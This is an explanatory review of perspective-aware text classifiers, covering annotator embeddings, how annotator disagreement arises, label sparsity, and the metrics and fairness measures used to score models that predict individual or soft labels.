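# Annotator embeddings and perspective-aware models for subjective classification

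## Subjective labels and the four things a classifier can predict

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as offensive or not, ironic or not, and positive or negative. Developers usually build one by paying people, called annotators, to label thousands of texts, then adjusting the program until its output matches those labels. This works well when annotators nearly always agree, but less well on subjective tasks, where attentive people choose different labels for the same joke or insult. Developers usually handle such disagreement by training on the majority's label. Perspective-aware models instead learn from each annotator's labels. Many of them learn an annotator embedding, a list of numbers that represents one person, and combine it with the text to predict how that person would label it.

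### One tweet, four targets

Elisa Leonardelli and colleagues released the MultiDomain Agreement dataset with *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021). It contains about 10,000 English tweets on Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19. Five annotators judged whether one of these tweets, "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist", is offensive. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) reports that two chose 0 (not offensive) and three chose 1 (offensive). We number the annotators so that their answers are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

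A classifier could predict four things about this tweet. The consensus label is the one the majority chose, here 1. The soft label is the share of annotators who gave each answer, here 0.4 for "not offensive" and 0.6 for "offensive". The individual labels are the five answers, each tied to the person who gave it, so a model has to predict 0 for annotator 1 and 1 for annotator 2. The group label is the one typical of a group of annotators, which can't be worked out here because the dataset identifies annotators only by ID number. If annotators 2, 4 and 5 were under thirty and the other two over fifty, the group labels would be 1 for the younger group and 0 for the older group.

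Three of the six annotators of HS-Brexit, a set of 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit, were Muslim immigrants in the UK, and the other three were not. Leonardelli and colleagues report that whenever the two groups split completely, the immigrants had marked the tweet as hateful and the others had not. These splits are three-to-three ties, and the 2023 release assigned the consensus label of a tie at random, so the "majority" label is arbitrary on the tweets where the groups differed most.

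The individual labels hold the most information. They determine the soft label, which determines the consensus, but neither step can be reversed. Five people can answer a yes-or-no question in 32 ways. Ten of those give the soft label (0.4, 0.6), and sixteen give the consensus label 1, including the case where all five agree on it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, sorts models by these same four targets and finds that researchers moved from predicting the consensus to predicting individuals, then groups, and lately whole distributions. The targets remain separate problems in practice. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that set soft labels and individual labels as two tasks on the same texts.

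Let *x* be an item (one text or a pair of texts), *a* an annotator, *g* a group of annotators and *y* a label. A model of the consensus or of the soft label computes p(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the item. A model of individual labels computes p(*y* | *x*, *a*), and a model of groups computes p(*y* | *x*, *g*).

### Why annotators disagree

Researchers commonly trace disagreement to the text, the design of the task, or the annotator. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates disagreement that comes from the text with a post that contains a reclaimed slur. Whether the post is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Annotators who don't know have to guess, and different guesses lead to different labels. The disagreement may well disappear if they are told who the author is.

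*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports the best evidence on task design. In its experiment, three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same criteria question with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.20 for the first group, 0.78 for the second and 0.15 for the third. The large rise in agreement therefore came from the detailed guidelines rather than from asking about criteria.

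Khurana and colleagues use the sentence "I hate boomers" to illustrate disagreement that comes from the annotator. The meaning is clear, but people differ over whether boomers are a group that hate speech can target. A line about age groups in the guidelines would settle that question, though, so the disagreement could also count as a matter of task design. Xu and Jurgens make the general point that the same text can be ambiguous under one formulation of a task and clear under another.

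More context does not remove all disagreement. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers of six languages read Reddit comments in their surrounding conversations and described what each comment implied. Many apparent disagreements were defensible alternative readings.

These distinctions affect what a model of annotators can learn. Knowing who labelled an item helps only when that person differs from others consistently, for instance by taking most jokes about nationalities as insults. When an item lacks context, knowing the annotator helps only if that person tends to fill such gaps in the same way. Everyone who labelled a given dataset usually had the same instructions, so a model trained on that dataset alone cannot learn how different instructions would have changed the labels.

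### From error to perspectivism

For a long time dataset builders treated disagreement as a defect. They collected several labels per item to guard against spam and carelessness, took the majority or the mean, and read low agreement as a sign of poor work. Statisticians refined this approach with models that infer one true label from unreliable annotators. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that the older view rests partly on confusing two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. If the text is about a community and only one of five annotators belongs to it, that annotator may be both the outlier and the best informed of the five.

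Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, called the alternative "data perspectivism". Its central claim is that some things have no single correct category, so a majority vote discards legitimate answers along with mistakes. Perspectivists also argue that classifiers can predict better when trained on all the labels, and that modeling only the majority is ethically wrong because it leaves out the people who are outvoted. Basile and colleagues extend the argument beyond matters of taste, citing a kappa of 0.25 among specialists grading slides of ovarian cancer. That is about as low as the agreement Röttger's group found when it asked annotators for their personal feelings about hate.

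They also distinguish weak perspectivism from strong. Weak perspectivists gather many labels per item but reduce them to one before training, while strong perspectivists keep them all through training and testing. Later writers have changed what the terms mean. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines the weak version as the belief that a correct answer exists and some annotators come closer to it, and the strong version as the belief that several valid answers coexist. Someone who is a strong perspectivist by this later definition may be a weak one by the earlier definition, because they believe several answers are valid but train on one label for a moderation system that has to leave a comment up or take it down.

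That practical need is behind the most serious reservation about perspectivism. A company that enforces a written content policy wants annotators to apply it whatever their own opinions, so it needs to correct their disagreements. Röttger and colleagues therefore advise dataset builders to decide in advance whether to survey opinions or encode one rule, and consider neither choice better in itself. The kappa of 0.78 in their experiment is evidence that people can follow a rule, but it doesn't measure whether the rule is right, so it does not refute the perspectivist claim. It does mean that dataset builders partly determine how subjective a dataset looks.

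### How a classifier learns from labels

Nearly all the models in this literature have a text encoder and an output layer. The encoder turns the item *x* into a vector *h*, a list of numbers that reflects the text's wording and meaning. In the base version of BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, the list has 768 numbers. The output layer computes a score for each label from *h* and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts both parts in many small steps to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. For a single label, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the label the annotator chose. If the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51 for an annotator who chose "offensive" and 0.92 for one who did not.

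Suppose a text-only model, which is given the tweet about German tourists but not who labelled it, trains on all five answers. It has one vector *h* for the tweet, so it must predict the same probabilities for every annotator. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the predicted probability of "offensive" is 0.6. A text-only model trained on separate labels therefore in effect learns the soft label. If it had to give one answer per person, it would predict 1 for everyone and be wrong about annotators 1 and 3.

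All five annotators agree on 42% of the tweets in MultiDomain Agreement. Nearly 30% have a four-to-one split and nearly 30% a three-to-two split. A text-only model that predicted the majority label for every tweet would therefore still get about 17% of the individual labels wrong. Annotator embeddings are meant to help predict some of that 17% correctly. An embedding adds a second vector *e* for the annotator, so that the model computes p(*y* | *h*, *e*) and can give different people different probabilities for the same text. It is unclear how much of the 17% any model could predict correctly, since some of those labels are mistakes.

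### Few labels per person

The numbers in *e* start as arbitrary values, and the model learns them from this one person's labels, which are few in most datasets. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight existing datasets with annotator IDs into a collection called TID-8. Five of the eight have more than 50 annotators. The last column below gives the share of all possible item-annotator pairs in each dataset that have a label (the labels per annotator divided by the number of items).

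| Dataset | What annotators judged | Annotators | Labels per annotator (mean) | Items (approx.) | Cells with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDomain Agreement | Is the tweet offensive? | 819 | 60 | 10,700 | 0.6% |
| Sentiment Analysis | How positive is the text? | 1,481 | 41 | 14,100 | 0.3% |
| Humor | Which of two texts is funnier? | 1,059 | 133 | 27,400 | 0.5% |
| CommitmentBank | Does the passage imply the statement? | 496 | 24 | 1,200 | 2% |
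| Go Emotions | Which kind of emotion is it? | 82 | 2,361 | 57,000 | 4% |

In MultiDomain Agreement, more than 99% of the annotator-item pairs have no label. Newer datasets are similarly sparse. The sarcasm corpus in the 2025 competition has 872 annotators and 31,984 labels, or about 37 labels per annotator. The competition's irony corpus has 506 annotators and 94,342 labels, which cover about 1% of its annotator-item pairs.

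Deng and colleagues give each annotator a vector as long as the encoder's, so with BERT base the model has to learn 768 numbers per annotator from about 60 yes-or-no answers. Annotators also rarely label the same texts. If the tweets in MultiDomain Agreement were assigned at random, two people with 60 labels each would share about a third of a tweet on average, so most pairs would share none. To learn that two people are alike, a model therefore usually has to compare their answers to similar texts, and it depends on the encoder to place those texts close together.

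The averages also don't show how unevenly the labels are spread across annotators. In every dataset except Sentiment Analysis, a small group supplied most of the labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual annotators contributed between 3 and 4,800 labels to Go Emotions. Three labels are too few to train a useful classifier, so for such annotators a model has to rely on what it has learned from everyone else.

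Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found that models did not predict annotators with few labels significantly worse than others. They measured squared error as a fraction of the squared width of the rating scale. Annotators one standard deviation below their dataset's average number of labels had an error only 0.001 higher, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Models did worse on annotators who disagreed more with others, with an error 0.025 higher (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation of disagreement.

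A plausible explanation is that the algorithms mostly reproduce the average opinion of each text, so they predict well for people who hold that opinion, even those who have labelled little. Consistent with this, the simplest baseline, the mean of an item's known ratings, beat every other algorithm on some datasets. The study is correlational, and Lowmanstone and colleagues did not test the effect of the same person supplying more or fewer labels. Even so, the models predict dissenters worst, and a majority vote would also have discarded those people's answers.

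## How the predictions are scored

Whether a model looks better or worse than a majority vote can depend on the score a researcher chooses. The five annotators of the earlier tweet about German tourists answered 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. A text-only model predicts 1 for everyone. An annotator model that has learned that annotator 1 is hard to offend, but nothing useful about annotator 3, might predict 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The annotator model's apparent advantage varies a lot from score to score.

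### Scores for individual labels

Accuracy is the share of individual labels that a model predicts correctly, here 0.6 for the text-only model and 0.8 for the annotator model. The error rate is the share it predicts incorrectly, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. Leonardelli and colleagues, who organised the 2025 competition on disagreement, computed the error rate for each item and averaged the results. Their irony corpus has between 2 and 21 annotators per item, so a label on an item with two annotators counts about ten times as much as one on an item with 21.

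F1 combines precision and recall for one label. Precision (P) is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of annotations with that label that the model predicts correctly. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low. For label 1, the text-only model has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.75. It never predicts label 0, so its F1 there is 0, and its macro F1, the mean over the two labels, is 0.375. The annotator model has an F1 of 0.86 for label 1 and 0.67 for label 0, so its macro F1 is 0.76. Macro F1 about doubles from the text-only model to the annotator model, while accuracy rises by a third. Some researchers report F1 only for the positive label, which here would rise from 0.75 to 0.86. F1 scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same version.

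Researchers normally compute F1 over a whole test set, which they can do in two ways. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) reports both. Global-level F1 is the macro F1 over all pairs of items and annotators. Annotator-level F1 is the macro F1 for each annotator separately, averaged over annotators. Suppose one of five annotators has 900 labels in the test set and a model gets 90% of them right, while the other four have 25 labels each and the model gets half of those right. Accuracy over all 1,000 pairs is 0.86, but the average over the five annotators is 0.58. F1 behaves similarly, so the global version favours models that do well on prolific annotators.

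The choice between global and annotator-level F1 changed the ranking of two models on all three datasets that Mokhberian and colleagues used. One model had a separate output layer for each annotator, and the other was a text-only model trained on majority labels. On MultiDomain Agreement, the model with separate layers had the higher global F1 (74.2 against 72.0, out of 100) but the lower annotator-level F1 (61.9 against 66.8), probably because the output layers of prolific annotators had enough training data and those of occasional annotators did not.

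Annotator-level F1 measures how well the model does for each person, which is what most perspectivists care about, but it is noisy. If someone has three labels in the test set, all of them 0, and the model gets all three right, that person's macro F1 is 1. If the model predicts 1 for one of them, macro F1 falls to 0.4, because the F1 for label 1 is now 0. This person counts as much in the average as someone with hundreds of labels.

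The error rate is too crude for ratings on a scale, since a near miss counts as much as a far one. The 2025 competition instead used a normalised absolute distance, which is the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the range of the scale. On a yes-or-no question, this distance equals the error rate. If the five annotators had rated the tweet's offensiveness 2, 4, 1, 5 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, a model that predicted 4 for everyone would be off by 2, 0, 3, 1 and 0 points, or 1.2 on average. The range is 4, so the normalised distance would be 0.30. The error rate would be 0.6, even if all three misses were by a single point.

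### Scores for the spread of opinion

Let *q* be the soft label, which for the tweet is 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive", and let *p* be the distribution a model predicts. Four scores for comparing *p* with *q* recur in this literature:

- Cross-entropy is −Σ *q* ln *p*, summed over the labels. It is the training penalty from the previous section, averaged over an item's annotators.
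- Manhattan distance is Σ |*p* − *q*|, the sum of the absolute differences. It runs from 0 to 2.
- Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn *p* into *q*, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of scale points it moves.
- Squared error, also called the soft Brier score, is Σ (*p* − *q*)².

The table gives all four for the tweet, for four possible predictions.

| Predicted share for "offensive" | Cross-entropy | Manhattan | Wasserstein | Squared error |
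|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 (majority label only) | infinite | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

Earlier rounds of the competition used cross-entropy. The organisers dropped it in 2025 because of an analysis by Rizzi and colleagues (2024). According to Leonardelli and colleagues, that analysis found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan or Euclidean distance suits yes-or-no tasks better. They also report that all the scores examined had limitations with more than two labels. Xu and Jurgens name two of the properties at issue, symmetry and fair penalties.

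A reader can't tell how good a cross-entropy of 0.5 is without knowing how divided the annotators were, because even a perfect prediction scores above 0 when annotators disagree. A perfect prediction of a 60/40 item has a cross-entropy of 0.67. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of only 0.51 on a tweet that all five annotators call offensive also gets 0.67, though it has badly misjudged the annotators. On MultiDomain Agreement, which mixes unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two items, a model that predicted every soft label exactly would still average about 0.34.

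Subtracting the entropy of *q*, the lowest value that cross-entropy can reach on an item, fixes this problem. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists this divergence among the scores already in use for soft labels. The amount subtracted is the same for every model on the same items, so the scores become easier to read without changing which model scores best.

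The asymmetry remains after the subtraction. Predictions of 0.8 and 0.4 are both off by 0.2, but 0.8 has the higher cross-entropy because it assigns less probability to the minority answer. A prediction of 1.0 has infinite cross-entropy, so one such item makes a model's average infinite. Whether this is a defect depends on how the probabilities are used. If someone relies on the model to anticipate complaints, ruling out an answer that two of five people gave is a serious mistake. But if the aim is only to compare how closely models reproduce the annotators' split, it makes little sense for one item to outweigh thousands of others.

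Manhattan distance has its own weakness on rating scales, because it ignores how far apart the ratings are. With the ratings 2, 4, 1, 5, 4, the soft label puts 0.2 on each of 1, 2 and 5, and 0.4 on 4. Suppose two models predict this label correctly, except that the first moves the 0.2 on rating 5 to rating 4 and the second moves it to rating 1. The Manhattan distance is 0.4 for both. The Wasserstein distance is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the first model and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for the second. The competition therefore used Manhattan distance for irony and textual entailment (whether one text follows from another), and Wasserstein distance for the sarcasm and paraphrase ratings. The largest possible Wasserstein distance is 5 on the six-point sarcasm scale and 10 on the eleven-point paraphrase scale, so scores on the two can't be compared directly.

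Another approach measures only how well a model predicts which items people will disagree about. Mokhberian and colleagues define the disagreement on an item as the share of votes that differ from the majority, which is 0.4 for the tweet. They compute the same share from the labels a model predicts for the same people, then correlate predicted with real disagreement across all items. For the tweet, the annotator model above predicts one dissenter out of five, a disagreement of 0.2. The text-only model always predicts 0, so its predictions don't correlate with real disagreement. On MultiDomain Agreement, the correlation was 0.33 for the model with separate output layers and between 0.37 and 0.39 for their own embedding model.

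A model can achieve a high correlation while predicting individuals poorly. If it predicted 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 for the tweet, it would match the disagreement exactly but get all five people's labels wrong. A model that predicted half the real disagreement on every item would have a perfect correlation. A related score correlates the entropy of the predicted distribution with that of the soft label, so it also works for models that predict only a distribution. A model can still score well on it with the labels reversed, because 60/40 and 40/60 have equal entropy.

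### Overconfidence when annotators are few

Manhattan distance is harder to justify when each item has only a few annotators. The soft label is then a small sample of a wider population's opinions, and the forecast with the best expected score may differ from the population's true share for each label.

Suppose 70% of people would call a tweet offensive, and five people chosen at random label it. The observed share can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. All five say yes with probability 0.17 and exactly four with probability 0.36, so the observed share is at least 0.8 slightly more than half the time, and its median is 0.8. The median always minimises the expected absolute difference, so the best forecast under Manhattan distance is 80%. Its expected distance is 0.334, compared with 0.346 for forecasting the true share, 70%.

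With five annotators, a model gets the best expected score by rounding its forecast to a multiple of one fifth. If 65% of people would say yes, as on this item, the best forecast is 60%, which is slightly too low and less certain than the true share. Above 87%, the best forecast is 100%, which leaves out a minority of up to 13%. The distortion gets worse with fewer annotators. With three, the best forecast is 100% once about 80% of people would say yes, and with one, it is 100% for any majority. Wasserstein distance has the same problem because, on a rating scale, it is also a sum of absolute differences, between the cumulative shares at each point.

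*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes how the competition's winning team chose what to submit. For individual ratings, the team submitted the median of the predicted distribution because it minimises the expected absolute distance. For soft labels, they tested several options on development data. Averaging the predicted distribution with a sharper one, built from the model's single best answers, worked best on the sarcasm and entailment datasets, while the original distribution did better on irony and paraphrase. These results only weakly support the argument about overconfidence, because sharpening helped on just two of the four datasets and would help under any score if the model's original forecasts were too spread out.

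Squared error avoids the problem. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses it because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities have the best expected score. In the 70% example, the expected squared error is 0.084 for a forecast of 70% and 0.104 for one of 80%. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper, so the competition lost this property when it replaced cross-entropy with distances. Squared error also penalizes large errors more heavily, which is why *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports it next to cross-entropy and Manhattan distance. In the table, replacing a forecast of 0.8 with one of 1.0 doubles the Manhattan distance but quadruples the squared error. Squared error seems the better replacement on yes-or-no items with around five annotators, since it is bounded,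 symmetric and 0 for a perfect match. On a rating scale, it ignores how far apart the ratings are, as Manhattan distance does.

### Seen and unseen annotators, and baselines

Scores also depend on whether the model was trained on labels from the annotators it is tested on. In a seen-annotator test, the training data includes other labels from annotators 1 to 5, and the model predicts their labels for a new tweet. In an unseen-annotator test, the training data includes no labels from these five people. Every annotator in the 2025 competition's test sets also appeared in its training data. Leonardelli and colleagues count this as a limitation because a deployed system would have to make predictions for new people.

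*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) builds an evaluation framework around that situation. It calls the people who supply training labels "annotators" and the people in the test set "users", and no one is in both groups. In the "named" setting, a model receives users' traits, such as gender or nationality, while in the "unnamed" setting it receives only an ID. In either setting, a few labels from the users may be mixed into the training data or supplied later to adapt a finished model, which gives four variants. The fifth is a named model that gets no labels from the users and applies what it has learned about a trait to new people. This variant has no unnamed version because a new ID carries no information about the user.

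Lo and colleagues also vary whether the test texts appear in the training data with other people's labels. Their baseline was RoBERTa, a text encoder similar to BERT. It had no information about the users, so it could learn only how other people judged the same texts. On DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, its macro F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.44 when the training data included the test conversations. On EPIC, an English irony corpus, its F1 for the ironic label rose from 0.555 to 0.579. An unseen-annotator test that shares texts with the training data therefore partly measures how well a model has memorized those texts.

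Information about the user helped RoBERTa unevenly. When the test texts were new, the baseline beat every version with user information in global F1 on EPIC and on HS-Brexit, the immigration dataset with six annotators. On DICES, adding user IDs and a few of the users' labels raised macro F1 from 0.34 to 0.43. Lo and colleagues also prompted the large language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral with five labelled examples from the user. On MultiDomain Agreement, these examples raised Llama's F1 from 0.556 to 0.613 and slightly lowered Mixtral's. On HS-Brexit, they lowered Llama's from 0.502 to 0.330 and raised Mixtral's from 0.255 to 0.448. Because the results vary so much, a gain for one model on one dataset is weak evidence that a method works in general.

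Holding out annotators is also useful for testing soft labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* retrained its models on the label shares of 80 of its 100 annotators and scored them against those of the other 20. Its conclusions held, which makes it unlikely that the models had merely learned the quirks of one group of annotators.

Whichever split a researcher uses, scores should be compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline ignores both the text and the annotator and always predicts the most frequent label in the training data. If 68% of all labels are "not ironic", its accuracy is 0.68, though its macro F1 is only 0.40. In the 2025 competition this baseline came fifth of eleven entries on individual labels, with an error rate of 0.316 on irony against 0.289 for the winner. An error rate of 0.3 on irony is therefore hardly better than the baseline's.

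A text-only model may also beat that baseline, so beating it does not prove that a model has learned about people. To measure how much knowing the annotator helps, researchers have to compare a model with an otherwise identical one that lacks this information. Even then, the gain may come only from learning how often each person says yes. The error rate also cannot reach 0 if people would answer differently when asked again, and some researchers correct for this.

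### Fairness to minority annotators

An average over annotators can hide a group for whom the model does badly. Mokhberian and colleagues check for this with a measure they call statistical parity. In fairness research, the term usually refers to how often two groups receive a favourable decision. Here the favourable outcome is a correct prediction, so the measure is the gap in accuracy between two groups of annotators, and 0 is the fairest value. On the tweet, the text-only model correctly predicts the labels of all three annotators in the majority but of neither dissenter, a gap of 1. The annotator model also gets one dissenter right, which halves the gap.

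They divide the annotators in two ways, comparing the quarter who agree least often with the majority to everyone else, and the quarter with the fewest labels to everyone else. The gaps on MultiDomain Agreement were as follows.

| Model | Gap for annotators who often dissent | Gap for annotators with few labels |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only, trained on majority labels | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Separate output layer per annotator | 0.07 | 0.14 |
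| Annotator embeddings | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Both models that learn from individual labels halved the gap for dissenters, but the one with separate output layers did worse for people with few labels, which fits its poor annotator-level F1. On this dataset, the text-only model had a smaller gap for people with few labels than the embedding model, although Mokhberian and colleagues conclude that embeddings are the most equitable choice for them. Embeddings had the smallest gap on the paper's other two datasets, but the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

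A small gap doesn't show that a model predicts well, because a model that was wrong about all five annotators of the tweet would have a gap of 0. The frequent dissenters also include both people with unusual opinions and people who clicked carelessly, and Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate the two. Frequent dissenters aren't necessarily members of a social minority either. PERSEVAL addresses that by reporting an F1 for each demographic group, but its published tables average the groups within each trait. An average of 0.6 over two groups could mean 0.6 for both, or 0.8 for one and 0.4 for the other.

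Xu and Jurgens object more generally that these evaluations describe disparities without specifying what would count as fair. The standard could be equal accuracy for everyone, a minimum accuracy for each group, or higher accuracy for the people a text targets. A model could meet one of these and fail the others, so researchers who call a model fair need to state which standard they mean.

### Whether the pattern of agreement survives

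A model can predict many individual labels correctly and still misrepresent who agrees with whom. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, propose two scores for this. The first, Difference of Inter-annotator Consistency (DIC), starts from Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce. They compute kappa for every pair of annotators over the items both labelled, and arrange the values in a matrix **M**. They then build a second matrix **M′** from the labels the model predicts for the same people and items. The score is

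DIC = ‖**M** − **M′**‖ / ‖**M**‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the model reproduces every pair's agreement exactly.

Suppose annotators 1 and 3 have a kappa of 0.8 with each other and 0.2 with annotator 2. A text-only model predicts the same labels for all three, so every predicted kappa is 1 and DIC is 0.77. A model whose predictions give kappas of 0.6 for annotators 1 and 3 and 0.3 for the other two pairs has a DIC of 0.16. It predicts too little agreement between annotators 1 and 3, but correctly predicts that they agree with each other more than either does with annotator 2.

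Zhang and colleagues tested DIC on images and video rather than text. Ten people had judged street scenes for qualities such as safety, and 13 had labelled emotions in video clips. Random labels gave a DIC between 0.86 and 0.93, and assigning the majority label to everyone gave 0.51 to 0.61. QuMAB, the best of four models of individual annotators, scored between 0.23 and 0.54. D-LEMA, the weakest, scored 0.62 for how happy a street looked, worse than the 0.54 from the majority label.

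DIC and accuracy mostly ranked the four models in the same order. One exception was street safety, where MaDL had the lowest accuracy (0.46) but the second-best DIC (0.29). It reproduced the relations between annotators fairly well but often got their answers wrong, so DIC is useful only alongside a score for individual labels.

For the second score, Behavior Alignment Explainability (BAE), Zhang and colleagues average the vectors in the model's second-to-last layer over all the items a person labelled, then measure how similar these averages are for each pair of people. BAE is 1 minus the relative difference between this similarity matrix and **M**, so higher is better. Random vectors scored 0.02 to 0.08, identical vectors for everyone scored 0.15 to 0.23, and QuMAB scored 0.29 to 0.54.

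These values are hard to interpret in absolute terms, because BAE compares two different kinds of number. If the vectors of annotators 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.6 to annotator 2, the model has ordered the pairs correctly, but its BAE is only 0.61 because 0.9 and 0.6 differ from 0.8 and 0.2. The averages also depend on which items each person labelled, so two like-minded people may look different.

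DIC and BAE both require pairs of annotators who labelled many of the same items. Most pairs in MultiDomain Agreement share no tweets, so a researcher could compute these scores only for the most prolific annotators. The scores would not cover occasional annotators, whose vectors are based on the least data.

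## From one output layer per annotator to one vector per annotator

The most direct way to predict each person's labels is to train a separate classifier on each person's answers. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, compared this with a design that takes less compute, in which all annotators share one text encoder and each has a separate output layer. The shared encoder worked better but still did badly for annotators with few labels, and later researchers replaced the separate layers with one shared layer and a vector for each annotator.

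### A separate output layer for each annotator

The encoder is BERT base, so a text's vector *h* has 768 numbers. For each label, annotator *a*'s output layer has 768 weights and one constant. The label's score is the dot product of *h* and the weights, plus the constant. The training loss for a text is the cross-entropy summed over only the annotators who labelled it, so missing labels cause no difficulty.

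The tweet about German tourists comes from a dataset with 819 annotators. Five of them labelled it, so its penalty has five terms. Training on this tweet adjusts the shared encoder and those five people's output layers, and leaves the other 814 layers unchanged. The model predicts the consensus label of a new text by taking a majority vote over all its output layers, because it has no list of who labelled that text.

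Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues first tested the design on the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators judged whether the posts were hate speech, with at least three annotators per post and about 4,800 labels per annotator. The table gives F1 out of 100 and the training time for one run. The two F1 columns are for different tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

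| Model | F1, consensus labels | F1, individual labels | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| Separate classifier per annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| One output layer with one yes-or-no output per annotator | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Separate output layer per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The last two designs can express exactly the same predictions. On a yes-or-no question, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, and that difference is a single weighted sum of *h*, which is what the third design computes. The 2.5-point gap between the two designs therefore comes from how training went rather than from the extra weights. Gaps of this size between other models may have similar causes.

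Separate layers also predicted the majority label better than the text-only model, which was built for that task. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that this is because majority labels are inconsistent. When different people judge two posts containing the same phrase, one post may be labeled hate speech and the other not, even though each person was consistent. Another possible reason is that the text-only model called too many posts hateful. Its precision was 49.5 and its recall 68.8, compared with 59.0 and 60.0 for separate layers. The two models disagreed on 1,945 posts, and in 58% of these the text-only model had flagged a post that most annotators found acceptable. A stricter threshold for flagging posts might have narrowed the gap.

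The separate layers also provide a measure of uncertainty. If a share *s* of them predicts "hate", the variance of the predictions is *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. This variance correlated better with the annotators' actual disagreement than two standard measures from a text-only model, its output probability and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its output changes. The variance averaged 0.049 when the predicted consensus was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a moderation team could use it to choose posts for human review.

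Predicting which posts will divide people does not require a separate layer for each annotator, however. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a model with the same encoder to predict disagreement directly. Its predictions correlated with real disagreement at 0.47, about the same as those of the models with individual outputs.

### Annotators with too few labels

The second test used GoEmotions, in which 82 people marked the emotions in Reddit comments. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues treated six emotions as six yes-or-no tasks. The model with a separate output layer for each annotator predicted the consensus better than the text-only model for joy and sadness, but worse for the other four. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and six had fewer than 100. The emotions were also rare, from 1.6% of labels for fear to 4.0% for joy, so a person with 100 labels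 would have marked fear once or twice, and some output layers had no positive examples.

With only the 53 annotators who had more than 1,000 labels, separate layers did better on four of the six emotions. On fear, they went from 4.0 points behind to 0.9 points ahead. The differences were small compared with the variation between runs, but they were in the expected direction.

Each label changes its annotator's output layer by an amount proportional to (*p* − *y*)*h*, where *p* is the predicted probability of "yes", *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and *h* is the text's vector. With plain gradient descent, the trained layer is therefore its random starting values plus a weighted sum of the vectors of the texts that annotator labelled. After three labels, the sum contains only three vectors in a 768-dimensional space, so the prediction for a new text that resembles none of the three depends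 mostly on the random starting values. Other annotators' labels improve *h* but don't change this annotator's layer.

The shortage is severe on MultiDomain Agreement, where Mokhberian and colleagues had an average of about 30 labels per annotator to train each output layer of 1,538 numbers. That is the dataset on which separate layers had a lower annotator-level F1 than the text-only model.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant penalty for having few labels, and their algorithms included separate-layer models. Their result is hard to compare with the one on MultiDomain Agreement because they trained on about 95% of the labels rather than half, and estimated one average effect for all the algorithms together. They also weighted annotators by their number of test labels, which gave the people with the fewest labels very little influence on the estimate. A weakness specific to separate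 layers could easily go unnoticed in this analysis.

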